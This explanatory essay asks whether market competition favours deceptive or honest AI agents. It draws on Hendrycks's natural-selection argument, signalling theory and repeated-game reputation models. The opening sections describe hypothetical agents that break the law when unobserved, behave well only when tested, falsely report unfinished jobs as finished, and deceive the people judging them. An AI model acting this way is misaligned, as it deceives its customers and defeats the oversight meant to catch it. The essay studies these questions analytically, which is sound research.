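# Does competition favour deceptive AI agents or honest ones with a reputation to keep?

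## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task through its own actions. It may answer customers, negotiate prices, bid for contracts, or write and run software. Most current agents run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of writing to produce text and code. Several firms sell agents, and people, companies and other agents choose among them when they need work done.

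Some researchers expect competition to favour deceptive agents, because an agent that is willing to deceive can do whatever an honest one can and has more options. Others expect it to favour honest agents, because customers take their business to partners they can trust. Both views draw on older work by biologists, who have asked for decades why animals do not deceive each other all the time, and by economists, who have asked how used cars get sold when buyers cannot easily judge their quality.

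### The case that deception wins

The best-known argument for the pessimistic view is in AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He imagines companies giving their agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits on how to reach them. One company writes "never break the law", while a less responsible one writes "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent may rarely break the law, but it has an option the first lacks whenever breaking the law would help and nobody would notice, so it tends to do better overall. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, adds that if the fine is small enough, the less restricted agent can break the law, pay the fine and still gain overall.

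Hendrycks moves from two agents to a whole population by using three conditions for natural selection set out by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. These conditions do not mention genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three.

- **Variation.** Agents differ. Companies adapt them to different jobs and set stricter or looser limits on their conduct.
- **Retention.** New agents resemble earlier ones. Developers build on their previous models, reuse training data and designs, and imitate rivals' successful products. Exact copying is unnecessary; some similarity between one version and the next is enough.
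- **Differing fitness.** Some agents spread faster than others. An agent may spread because it is useful, but also because it merely appears useful, or because its owner would find it awkward to switch off.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) has since reported a more literal form of retention, in which a language model can reproduce itself with heritable variation while the software around it supplies execution and training, much as a host cell does for a virus. It also found that a lineage stops evolving once it copies itself perfectly. Hendrycks's argument does not depend on self-copying, because developers who copy whatever sells are enough to provide retention.

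Hendrycks next argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish traits. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Lions kill cubs that other males have fathered, and cuckoos leave their eggs for other birds to raise. He counts deception among these traits and doubts that testing can remove it. Volkswagen installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, and an agent that behaves well only when tested would pass in the same way. He also does not expect careful developers to prevent selfish agents from spreading, because a company that insists on unselfish agents may lose to a competitor that does not.

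Hendrycks also considers whether cooperation, which evolves too, might protect people. Under direct reciprocity, one party helps another because it expects the favour back. Under indirect reciprocity, it helps because a good reputation brings help from third parties. Both work only while the other side has something to offer. Hendrycks expects AI systems eventually to surpass humans by so much that they would gain little from cooperating with them, and he compares this to the relationship between people and ravens.

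This objection is narrower than the rest of his argument because it concerns a future in which humans have nothing to trade. Hendrycks allows that AI systems might well reciprocate with one another, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* grants that humans would at first select cooperative ones. As long as customers pay for what agents do, his doubts about reciprocity give no reason to think a good reputation is worthless.

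### The case that customers choose otherwise

The economist Tyler Cowen made the simplest reply, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He observed that people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that few employers look for ruthless assistants. He added that humans can write contracts that reward an AI system for good work, as they do with one another. His main complaint was that Hendrycks had offered a chain of verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists and economists would both give a formal model.

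The complaint has force, and one piece of mathematics that Hendrycks himself cites shows where the gap lies. The Price equation describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Let z be an agent's readiness to deceive and w the number of successors it leaves, with w̄ the average of w. The first term is the covariance between z and w, which is positive if more deceptive agents leave more successors and negative if they leave fewer. The second term covers changes between an agent and its successors, for example when a developer trains a fault out of the next version. Lewontin's conditions guarantee that selection takes place but do not determine the sign of the covariance, and the two camps disagree about that sign.

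If one agent's permitted actions include all of another's and some extra, its best available result can never be worse, provided everybody else treats the two agents alike. This argument seems to favour deceptive agents, but customers who suspect which agent might cheat will treat the two differently. They may give the restricted agent work that they would never give the other, in which case having fewer options brings it more business.

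In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich develop the reply by comparing AI systems to domesticated animals. Dogs satisfy Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders decided which animals would reproduce and often killed the aggressive ones. AI developers and their customers are now in the breeder's position. Market competition need not change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad safety records. Boudry and Friederich point to Pan Am, whose security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they were to "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

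The airline case is weaker support than it looks, because a crash is public and investigators trace its cause, whereas a customer may never learn that an agent skipped a check or slanted a report. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders of AI must judge it by its outward behaviour, which limits their chance of finding rare but catastrophic failures, and that deception gives a system leverage over the people judging it. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the same researchers distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. A market for agents has features of both, because people choose the agents but no single person sets the criteria.

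The reply from customer choice also depends on who is deceived. It is strongest when the victim is the customer who decides whom to hire, because being cheated gives that customer a reason to leave. But an agent that deceives a regulator or a rival on the customer's behalf may be what the customer wanted, and Hendrycks's law-breaking agent is an example. Boudry and Friederich concede a similar point about breeding, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

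### Fitness, deception and honest signals

An AI agent's fitness is how fast its type spreads, relative to rival types, as people copy, buy, deploy or imitate it. The type may be a whole model or just a way of behaving, such as a bargaining strategy that several firms program into their agents. Suppose two types start with 100 copies each, and a year later there are 150 of one and 120 of the other. Both have grown, but the first is fitter, and its share of the market has risen from 50 to about 56 per cent. Fitness does not measure quality or moral worth. It also differs from the profit an agent makes for its owner. Profit is often why others copy an agent, but one that earns a great deal and then causes a scandal may not be copied at all.

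Biologists often define deception by its function, as behaviour that benefits an actor by causing a false belief or a mistaken response in another, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, the killdeer, an American bird, feigns injury, which draws predators away from its nest. By this definition, an AI agent that reports an unfinished job as finished is deceptive if the report wins it more work, and we can say so without settling whether language models have intentions. An error that brings the agent no advantage is not deception.

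An honest signal matches, on average, the quality or intention that receivers take it to show, closely enough that they benefit from responding to it. A restaurant's hygiene grade is an honest signal if diners who rely on it eat more safely than diners who ignore it, even though inspectors sometimes give a kitchen the wrong grade.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Driving on the right is an example, because a driver who keeps left does badly in a country where everyone else keeps right. In the formal definition, E(A, B) is the payoff to an individual playing A against one playing B. Strategy S is stable if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T). The second condition covers newcomers that do as well as the majority against the majority, but worse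 than the majority against other newcomers.

Under frequency-dependent selection, a type's success depends on how common it is. Harmless flies that look like wasps escape birds as long as most striped insects can sting. If the flies multiply, birds learn that striped insects are often safe to eat, and the resemblance protects the flies less. This is one reason competition between deceivers and honest types need not eliminate either. Hendrycks notes that stable outcomes in nature often include both organisms that deceive and organisms that don't.

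### A single deal with a stranger

We can quantify the dispute with a simple game. A customer decides whether to delegate a task to an agent. If the customer delegates, the agent either does the work honestly or cheats, for instance by taking the fee and skipping the difficult part.

| | Agent's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Customer delegates, agent works honestly | 4 | 3 |
| Customer delegates, agent cheats | 6 | −4 |
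| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the customer and the agent meet only once, the customer knows nothing about this agent's past, and nobody will hear afterwards what it did. We can solve the game by starting from the last move. Once the agent has the task, it gets 6 from cheating and 4 from honest work, so an agent that cares only about its payoff cheats. The customer can predict this and stays away, because delegating would mean losing 4. Both end with 0, although an honest deal would have given the agent 4 and the customer 3. A promise to behave does not help, because an agent that planned to cheat would make the same promise.

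A similar problem arises in the used-car market. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recounts, George Akerlof showed in 1970 that a buyer who cannot trust the seller's account of a car may refuse to buy, even when the car is sound and the seller would gladly reveal its condition. The good trade fails there because the buyer doesn't know the car's condition, and it fails in the trust game because the person deciding whether to trust the agent doesn't know what it will do next.

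The outcome is less stark if some agents are built to be honest and work properly whatever the payoffs. Let p be the share of honest agents in an anonymous pool. A customer who delegates to one at random expects 3p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If 80 per cent of agents are honest at the start, customers delegate, expecting a gain of 1.6 each time, and the honest agents earn 4 while the cheats earn 6. If developers copy each type in proportion to its earnings, the honest share falls to 73 per cent after one round of copying, 64 per cent after two and 54 per cent after three. Customers then stop delegating, and every agent earns nothing.

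Hendrycks's mechanism fully applies in this pool. At every step, the agents with more options outcompete the agents with fewer, and they ruin their own market by doing so. Being honest doesn't protect an agent from this, because customers cannot tell which agents are honest.

The particular numbers affect only the 57 per cent threshold and the speed of the decline. The single-deal result follows from any payoffs for which the agent prefers cheating to honest work and honest work to no deal, while the customer prefers honest work to no deal and no deal to being cheated. The result also depends on anonymity. An agent that meets its customers again may earn more by staying honest if it values future business enough, and even a stranger would give the task to an agent that visibly could not cheat.

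### Evidence that could decide the matter

Whether real markets for AI agents resemble the anonymous pool is partly a question of fact, which several kinds of evidence can help answer. Game theory and signalling theory can show when honesty is stable and reveal when an argument has left out a necessary condition, but they can't show how often those conditions hold. Biology can provide evidence about how often deception occurs and what limits it, though from organisms that have no contracts or reviews. Field biologists can measure how many signals are false among animals that have been under selection for a very long time. Experimenters can test causes by making an animal or plant cheat its partner and recording whether the partner punishes it or leaves. Studies of whole populations can show whether cheats take over or settle at a stable share. Comparisons between species can show whether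 cleverer animals deceive more, though it is hard to separate the effect of intelligence from that of other differences between species.

Market data come closer in that respect. Prices and sales on trading sites can show what buyers will pay for a seller's good record, although trusted sellers may also differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Experiments with language-model agents study the right subject, and researchers can switch ratings or penalties on and off while keeping the rest of the market fixed. But the experimenter sets the rules, including how easily lies are detected. The record of deployed systems and the companies that build them involves real customers and real money, but it is short and omits deceptions that nobody has noticed.

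## Signalling theory: what keeps a signal honest

A stranger's promise alone could not make the single deal described earlier work, but other messages do persuade. Employers pay more to people with degrees, and parent birds feed the chicks that beg. In each case the sender knows something the receiver cannot observe, such as its ability or hunger, and could sometimes gain by exaggerating. Signalling theory tries to explain why receivers can rely on such messages.

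### Zahavi's handicap

For decades, biology's leading explanation for honest signals was the handicap principle. The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden. A weak male with a long train would probably die before breeding age, so a male that survives that long with one is likely to be strong. Zahavi later argued that waste itself makes a signal believable, since only an animal with plenty to spare can be so wasteful. He extended the principle to all communication, even between the cells of a body.

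Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace the reception of this idea. The biologist John Maynard Smith objected that a female who picks a burdened male passes the burden on to her offspring, and that verbal argument alone could not settle whether the male's better genes would make up for it. Three early models did not support Zahavi's idea. In one, any advantage to choosy females soon disappeared. The idea failed even in another model, in which daughters inherited their father's quality without his ornament. Richard Dawkins objected that if selection favoured burdens because they were burdens, it ought to produce males with one leg and one eye.

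In 1977 Zahavi answered his critics with a different proposal. He now suggested that males adjust their displays to their own condition, and that a display of a given size costs a strong male less than a weak one. This proposal doesn't require waste, and Zahavi himself wrote that such an advertisement might work "with very small cost". He never said how it related to his old proposal, and most biologists took it for a refinement.

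### Why Grafen's model looked like proof

The biologist Alan Grafen changed the prevailing opinion in 1990. In his model, males differ in a quality that females cannot see, and each male chooses how much to advertise. Advertising more reduces a male's chance of survival, and the reduction is greater for low-quality males. Females judge males by their advertising. At equilibrium, better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. Grafen concluded that persuasive signalling "necessarily involves waste, as only costs enforce honesty", and that Zahavi had been right.

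Maynard Smith apologised to Zahavi in public, and Dawkins changed his mind in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. Their response is understandable, because critics had long objected that Zahavi's idea failed whenever anyone put it into equations, and in the new equations signals were honest, costly, and costlier for worse males.

The economist Michael Spence had published a nearly identical model in 1973, about job applicants. In it, a degree teaches nothing useful, but less able people need more time, money and effort to earn one. If the higher salary is worth that effort to able students but not to the others, only the able ones will study, and employers can treat the degree as evidence of ability. Spence stated that the signal distinguishes applicants only if more productive people need less time, money or effort to acquire it. He did not claim that able students had to waste anything.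 Grafen cited related work in economics but thought that it and the biological models shed little light on each other. That now looks like a missed chance, because Spence had already identified the key assumption.

### The cost that a liar would face

A small example shows which cost keeps a signal honest. Agents are either good or bad, and both types get 10 if they are trusted and 0 if they are not. Customers begin by trusting any agent that sends the signal. The rows of the table differ only in what the signal costs to send.

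| Cost to a good type | Cost to a bad type | Good type's gain from sending | Bad type's gain from sending | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 7 | −2 | Good types only |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | Good types only |
| −1 | 12 | 11 | −2 | Good types only |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 | Both |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 | Both |

The signal stays honest when the good type's cost falls from 3 to 0, and even when good types are paid to send it, as in the third row. But when the bad type's cost drops from 12 to 8, lying becomes profitable and the signal stops separating the two types. Raising the good type's cost to 9, as in the last row, does not fix this, and customers still learn nothing from the signal. The signal is fully honest when sending it costs good types less than they gain from being trusted and costs bad types more than they would gain.

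The value of being trusted can differ between types, as can the cost of signalling. A begging call might take the same effort from every chick, but a meal is worth more to a hungry one, so there can be a level of begging that is worthwhile only for hungry chicks. In the delegation game described earlier, the difference favours the cheat, to whom a customer's trust was worth 6, compared with 4 for an honest agent. A signal could make that market work only if it cost a cheat more than 6 and an honest agent less than 4. Likewise, to be an honest signal, an AI developer's pledge of good conduct has to cost a dishonest developer more than trust is worth to it, and an honest developer less.

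Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model had always worked this way and that Grafen had misread it. His equations constrain the marginal cost, the cost of advertising a little more, which is the cost that differs between good and poor males. The equations do not require an honest male's total cost to be positive. That result came from a separate assumption that the worst males' signals cost them nothing. Penn and Számadó also reject the word "waste", because a train that brings a peacock more offspring than it costs him is an investment. They add that Grafen never answered Maynard Smith's original objection, because Grafen's companion genetic model made male quality depend on the environment, so offspring could not inherit it.

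Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, put the point in general form. Let q be the sender's quality and z the amount of some resource it asks for, such as food. B(z) is the benefit of getting that amount, and ẑ is the amount the receiver would choose to give if it knew q. Signalling adds a further term T to the sender's fitness, and honesty is stable when T has this form:

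T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The second term removes the sender's reason to ask for a little more than ẑ. When ε is above zero, the third term makes ẑ the sender's best request rather than its worst. D(q) is how much an honest sender loses or gains by signalling, and it affects neither condition.

Suppose each worm is worth 1 to a chick, so that B(z) = z, and that the parent would want to give this chick 4 worms. With ε = 1 and no higher terms, a chick that asks for 4 ends up with 4 + D. If it asks for 5, it gets one more worm but loses 2 through the other terms, which leaves it with 3 + D. The chick is therefore better off by 1 if it asks honestly, whether D is −3, 0 or +3.

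The algebra is more complicated when a signal affects both survival and mating success, because the two multiply and so are no longer independent terms: a male that dies before the breeding season gains nothing from being attractive. Even then, some honest signals are harmless or beneficial to produce. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage, 2022) also uses this multiplication to explain why males in poor condition do not exaggerate. To recover Grafen's result, Számadó and colleagues had to add two assumptions: that stronger signals are always more harmful to produce, and that the lowest-quality senders send no signal and suffer no harm. Both may be realistic for some animals, but together they rule out harmless signals before the analysis begins.

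Studies cited in the paper found that the peacock's train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster. These findings weaken the standard example of the handicap principle, though they don't rule out other costs, such as growing the feathers. However, some of the equilibria that the paper's model counts as honest have signals that first rise and then fall with quality, so a receiver cannot tell a sender's quality from the signal. The model also does not show that a population would ever reach an honest equilibrium.

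### What remains of the handicap

Grafen has since conceded part of this. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) accept that honest signallers need not lose much fitness by signalling, and ask when they will. Their model starts with a trait that already differs between good and poor males for practical reasons. For example, the best tail length for flying might be longer in better males. Once females use tails to judge males, each male gains by growing his tail beyond its best length for flight, but he flies worse the further he goes beyond it.

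The result depends on β, the rate at which the best tail length for flying rises with a male's quality. If β is high, to pass as a good male, a poor one would have to grow a tail far too long for him. Few would try, so good males can stay close to their own best length. If β is low, a poor male could pass with a tail only slightly too long for him, so good males must grow theirs well beyond their best length to stand out. With the model's other scales set to 1, the excess length of high-quality males approaches 1/β, so halving β doubles that limit. Signals stay honest at every value of β because a false one would do a male more harm than good.

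The two camps agree on that point, and part of their dispute is about what to call the "handicap principle". In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) object that some authors redefined the principle to match Grafen's model and then counted the model as support for it. The objection is fair. But the general model allows D(q) to take any value, so it cannot predict how extravagant a signal will be. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen predict that honest senders will spend heavily where liars could almost afford to copy them. Expensive signals may therefore be common in some markets without being necessary for honesty.

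The trade-off account also makes it easier to predict who will lie. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* gives the example of animals that display more when they are close to death. They have little future to protect, so they lose less by putting too much into a signal, and the trade-off that kept them honest weakens.

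### Shared interests, unfakeable signals and punishment

Honesty is easiest when both sides benefit from the same outcome. When insects attack a plant, other plants linked to it by underground fungi raise their defences, and some biologists have taken this for a warning from the victim. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (Scott, Kiers and West, 2025) presents a model in which selection removes any tendency for plants to warn each other, because neighbouring plants compete and a warning helps a rival. But selection can favour a fungus that detects the attack and warns the other plants, because it trades nutrients for their carbon and does better when they are healthy. The fungus never gains by raising a false alarm, which would only weaken its trading partners. Even where interests conflict, signals that take little effort to send can evolve if the same individuals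 deal with each other repeatedly, according to *Cheap talk when interests conflict*.

Some signals, which biologists call indices, are honest because the sender cannot fake them. The calls of toads and red deer stags are thought to reveal body size because a small body cannot produce the call of a large one. Számadó, Zachar and Penn argue that indices also depend on trade-offs and are not a separate explanation of honesty. In practice, it is often hard for an observer to distinguish a signal that is impossible to fake from one that could be faked but would leave the sender far worse off.

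Receivers can also deter lying by punishing it, as wasps do when a rival has a false badge of strength. The biologist Magnus Enquist showed in 1985 that this can keep a signal honest even when it takes no effort to send. In his game, two animals want the same prize, and each knows whether it is strong or weak. Each sends one of two effortless signals. Honest strong animals signal strength and attack anyone else who does the same. Honest weak animals signal weakness, give way to the strong, and fight each other.

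Suppose the prize is worth 10 and half the animals are weak. When two weak animals fight, each wins half the time and loses 3 to injuries, so each gets 2 on average. An honest weak animal gets 0 against strong opponents and 2 against weak ones, an average of 1. A weak animal that bluffs takes the whole prize from other weak ones, but strong opponents attack it. If it loses 12 in such an attack, bluffing yields 10 half the time and −12 the other half, an average of −1, so honesty is stable. This holds only if a bluffer cannot run away when a strong animal attacks.

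### When honest and dishonest signals persist together

If a bluffer loses only 6 to the attack, bluffing averages 2 and honesty 1, so bluffers spread and begin to meet one another. In an early version of the game by Számadó, each bluffer gets only 2 from such a meeting, compared with 10 from meeting an honest weak animal. The advantage of bluffing therefore shrinks as bluffing becomes more common, an effect called frequency-dependent selection. The advantage disappears when a third of the weak animals bluff. At that point, honest and bluffing weak animals both average about 0.67, which is less than they averaged when all were honest.

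Other modellers disputed that evolution would produce such a mixture. They objected that earlier simulations had allowed too few strategies and used questionable payoffs, and their own simulations produced no signalling. In *When honesty and cheating pay off*, Számadó (2017) reran the game with all 36 strategies, both the earlier payoffs and the critics' payoffs, and two kinds of starting population. Honest and mixed outcomes still evolved under both sets of payoffs. Signalling nearly vanished only when he combined the critics' payoffs and costs with a starting population that behaved at random.

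That supports his claim that honest and deceptive signals can coexist, but it doesn't show that they often do, because most of his simulations used costs and prizes from ranges in which signalling had already evolved in earlier work. The starting point also affected the results. Számadó suggests that real signals begin as cues, such as the opening movements of a fight, from which an opponent can already learn something before anyone has a reason to fake them.

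Mixtures of honest and dishonest signals also arise when signals are costly, and one reason to expect them is that full honesty can require a very high cost. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a child signals its need to a donor. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* recounts that complete honesty is stable in this game only if the signal costs the child a good deal. Quanta Magazine (2013) describes a result by the biologist Carl Bergstrom and colleagues in which the cost needed for honesty is so high that both sides would be better off if the signal had never evolved. Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger (2013) found an alternative in which signals are only partly honest. It is stable at both low and high signal costs, and simulated populations could reach it.

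Partial honesty can also be stable. Suppose half of all agents are good and the signal costs a good type 3 and a bad type 8, as in one row of the table above. As in the delegation game, a customer gains 3 from a good agent and loses 4 to a bad one. If customers trust only 80 per cent of the agents that send the signal, a bad type expects 8 from sending it, which equals its cost, while a good type keeps 5. If three quarters of the bad types send the signal, four in every seven senders are good, and customers break even by trusting them. Nobody can then do better by changing strategy. Without signals, customers would trust no one, because too few agents are good. The signal therefore wins business for good types, but customers gain nothing on average.

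This mixture survives as long as the signal costs bad types more than good ones, even though the difference is too small to keep every sender honest. As the bad type's cost falls towards 3, customers trust fewer senders and the good type's profit disappears. If AI tools made a signal easier for dishonest sellers to copy, it could gradually lose its value in this way.

Several results suggest that partial honesty is a more realistic expectation than full honesty. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, studied Spence's education game with strategies that spread according to their success, and found that the types were unlikely to separate fully, while partly informative mixtures played an important role. Johnstone and Grafen (1993), in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle*, concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur, even though Grafen was the handicap principle's main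 defender. Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020), in *Communication without common interest*, observed partly informative communication among people in a laboratory when the cost of signalling was too low to align their interests.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn go further and argue that a signal can persist without being honest even on average. A signal persists because receivers gain from heeding it, and that gain depends on the stakes as well as on how often the signal is true. For example, an animal that flees from a false alarm loses a few seconds of feeding, but one that ignores a real alarm may lose its life, so animals can benefit from responding to an alarm that is usually false.

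### A test with human players

The handicap principle and the trade-off account make different predictions, and Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested them on 196 students in Budapest. The students played a game in which a signaller sent one of two symbols to a receiver, who then decided whether to hand over a resource. The computer secretly made each signaller high- or low-quality. A signaller who got the resource won 1,200 forints. A receiver won 1,200 for giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing it to a low-quality one. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the players changed partners and roles between rounds.

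The researchers independently varied two costs, with three settings for each, which made nine versions of the game. High-quality signallers paid 100 forints for the stronger signal, paid nothing, or earned 100 forints by sending it. The stronger signal cost the same as the weaker one, cost both types of signaller 1,500 forints more, or cost low-quality signallers 1,500 more and high-quality signallers only 200 more. The handicap principle predicts honesty whenever high-quality signallers pay for the stronger signal, whereas the trade-off account predicts it only when the extra cost differs between the types.

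| Games in which ... | Honest signals | Responses that followed the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| both signals cost the same | 49.1% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| the stronger signal cost both types 1,500 more | 55.9% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| it cost low-quality signallers far more extra | 71.0% | 66.4% | 58.1% |
| high-quality signallers earned 100 by sending it | 59.4% | 55.6% | 54.8% |
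| it was free to high-quality signallers | 57.0% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| high-quality signallers paid 100 to send it | 60.3% | 56.6% | 51.5% |

The trade-off had a large effect on honesty, while the cost to high-quality signallers had no statistically significant effect. Receivers did better than chance only when the extra cost differed between the types of signaller. Honesty was highest in the version that combined this difference with a payment to honest signallers, which is the opposite of what the handicap principle predicts.

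However, the cost to high-quality signallers varied by at most 200 forints, while the extra costs for the two types differed by as much as 1,300. The experiment is therefore good evidence that honest signallers need not pay, but it provides little evidence about what a heavy cost would do.

Players were also far from fully honest, even in the games that favoured honesty most. In the last rounds of those games, more than 90 per cent of low-quality signallers used the weaker signal, but only about 65 per cent of high-quality signallers used the stronger one, so understating quality was a bigger problem than bluffing. Some players tried to signal honestly even where the payoffs gave them no reason to. Számadó and colleagues suggest that switching roles may have encouraged this, since a player who signalled in one round might have to rely on other people's signals in the next. A firm that only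 sells doesn't switch roles, so it has less of this incentive to be honest.

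## Repeated-game theory: when a reputation is worth keeping

A firm that only sells may still have reason to be honest if it wants to sell again. The single deal with a stranger fell through because the agent would have gained 6 by cheating and only 4 by working honestly. Game theorists have worked out how these incentives change when the agent expects further deals and customers can respond to its past conduct.

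### How much the future has to matter

Suppose an agent makes one deal after another on those same terms. Let d be the weight it gives to the next deal compared with the present one, which is below 1 because later income is worth less and the next deal may never come. If we ignore interest, d is the chance of another deal, and the agent can expect 1 / (1 − d) deals in all. Each time it cheats, customers find out with probability p, and then nobody hires it again.

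An agent that is always honest expects 4 + 4d + 4d² + …, which adds up to 4 / (1 − d). One that always cheats earns 6 per deal but reaches the next deal only if it escapes detection, so it expects 6 / (1 − d(1 − p)). Honesty pays when the honest total is at least as large, which simplifies to:

d ≥ 2 / (2 + 4p)

The 2 in the numerator is the extra profit from cheating once, and the 4 is the honest profit per deal that the agent risks losing by cheating. The threshold is the same for an agent that plans to cheat once and then deal honestly.

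Customers also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse an honest agent with probability f per deal, and it too loses all its custom, its expected total falls to 4 / (1 − d(1 − f)) and the threshold becomes:

d ≥ 2 / (6(1 − f) − 4(1 − p))

| Chance of catching a cheat (p) | Chance of accusing an honest agent (f) | Honesty pays if d is at least | Expected deals at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
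| 0.25 | 0 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 21 |

With perfect detection, even a modest chance of repeat business keeps the agent honest. When detection is poor, false accusations greatly weaken the incentive to be honest, because an honest agent can then expect to earn little more in future than a cheat. Once the false accusation rate f exceeds two thirds of the detection rate p, the agent does better by cheating, however patient it is. If customers catch one cheat in ten, for example, this happens when they wrongly accuse more than one honest agent in 15.

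Meeting the threshold makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. If customers expect every agent to cheat, they hire nobody, and an agent without future custom has no reason to be honest. The threshold is calculated for customers who respond to cheating as harshly as they can. If some never hear about the cheating, or come back after a while, honesty requires a larger d.

### Why honest sellers need a profit

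The calculation gave the honest agent a profit of 4 per deal, but competition may reduce that profit. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) examined a market in which no court enforces promises and managers do not value honesty for its own sake. They assumed that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. Even so, every firm cheats at the ordinary competitive price, because that price just covers the cost of good work. A firm would make no profit on future honest sales, so it loses nothing when cheating drives its customers away.

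Firms stay honest only if the price is high enough that the future profits a cheat would lose are worth more than its one-off gain. This extra is a trust premium, and Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large it has to be:

premium = r × (cost of good work − cost of the worst work a seller could pass off as good)

Here r is the interest rate over the time between sales. Suppose a proper repair costs the seller 100, a careless one costs 60, and r is 5 per cent. Cheating saves 40 once. A premium of 2 on every future sale is also worth 40 today, so a price of 102 is just enough to keep the seller honest. A newcomer without a reputation can charge only 60 at first, so it loses 40 on its first proper repair and then earns it back at 2 per sale. If the premium were larger, more newcomers would enter and competition would bring it back down.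 The premium therefore only repays the cost of building a reputation.

If customers discover careless work only some of the time, r in the formula is divided by the chance of discovery. With a one-in-ten chance, the premium rises from 2 to 20 and the price to 120. Long delays before discovery and long gaps between purchases also raise the premium. For AI agents, this suggests that trustworthy work should cost more where customers find it hard to check. In the delegation game, with the same interest rate and chance of discovery, competition could push the honest agent's profit from 4 down to 1 before cheating became worthwhile.

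Shapiro also considered minimum quality standards. If the law banned repairs that cost less than 80 to do, a cheat could save only 20, and the premium would fall from 2 to 1. Buyers of good work would gain, but those who preferred the cheapest repairs could no longer get them.

Sellers may also compete for the premium by spending on things that are worthless to anyone else, such as a brand or an advertising campaign. Klein and Leffler argued that customers can take such spending as a sign of good conduct. The signalling trade-off applies here too, because a firm that plans to cheat and leave will not be around long enough to recover the money.

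Honest sellers may gain customers as well as a higher price. In Rogerson's model (*Reputation and Product Quality*, 1983), buyers cannot judge quality perfectly even after using a product. High-quality firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But any such reward comes late, and Shapiro (*Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, 1982) showed that this delay keeps quality below the level sellers would choose if buyers could see it, at least when sellers fix their quality once and for all.

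### Known end dates and doubts about the agent

So far there could always be another deal. If both sides instead know there will be exactly 20, the agent has no future business to protect in the last one, so it would cheat, and the customer, expecting this, stays away. The agent then has nothing to protect in the nineteenth deal either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, so nobody ever hires the agent. An AI agent with a published retirement date would face this problem if its reputation ended with it. The date matters less if the reputation belongs to a firm that goes on trading, or if the owner can sell the name.

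In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that an ordinary agent can profit by imitating one that is honest whatever the payoffs, if customers merely suspect it might be of that kind. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) summarises their argument.

In the delegation game, suppose customers see the agent's whole record and think there is a 10 per cent chance that its makers built it to be honest. An ordinary agent that cheats reveals that it wasn't, and gets no more work. For a single deal, customers hire the agent only if they think this chance is at least 4/7, or 57 per cent. With n deals left, the threshold falls to (4/7)ⁿ, which is 33 per cent for two deals, 6 per cent for five and 0.4 per cent for ten. If the agent values all 20 deals equally, an ordinary one works honestly in the first 15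 and then cheats with increasing probability. Each honest result in the last five makes customers more confident that the agent was built to be honest, because an ordinary one might well have cheated.

In the anonymous pool described earlier, a 10 per cent share of honest agents would have been far too small to support any trade. When customers can see each agent's record, this small minority gives the rest a reason to behave honestly, because ordinary agents do well only while customers might mistake them for honest ones.

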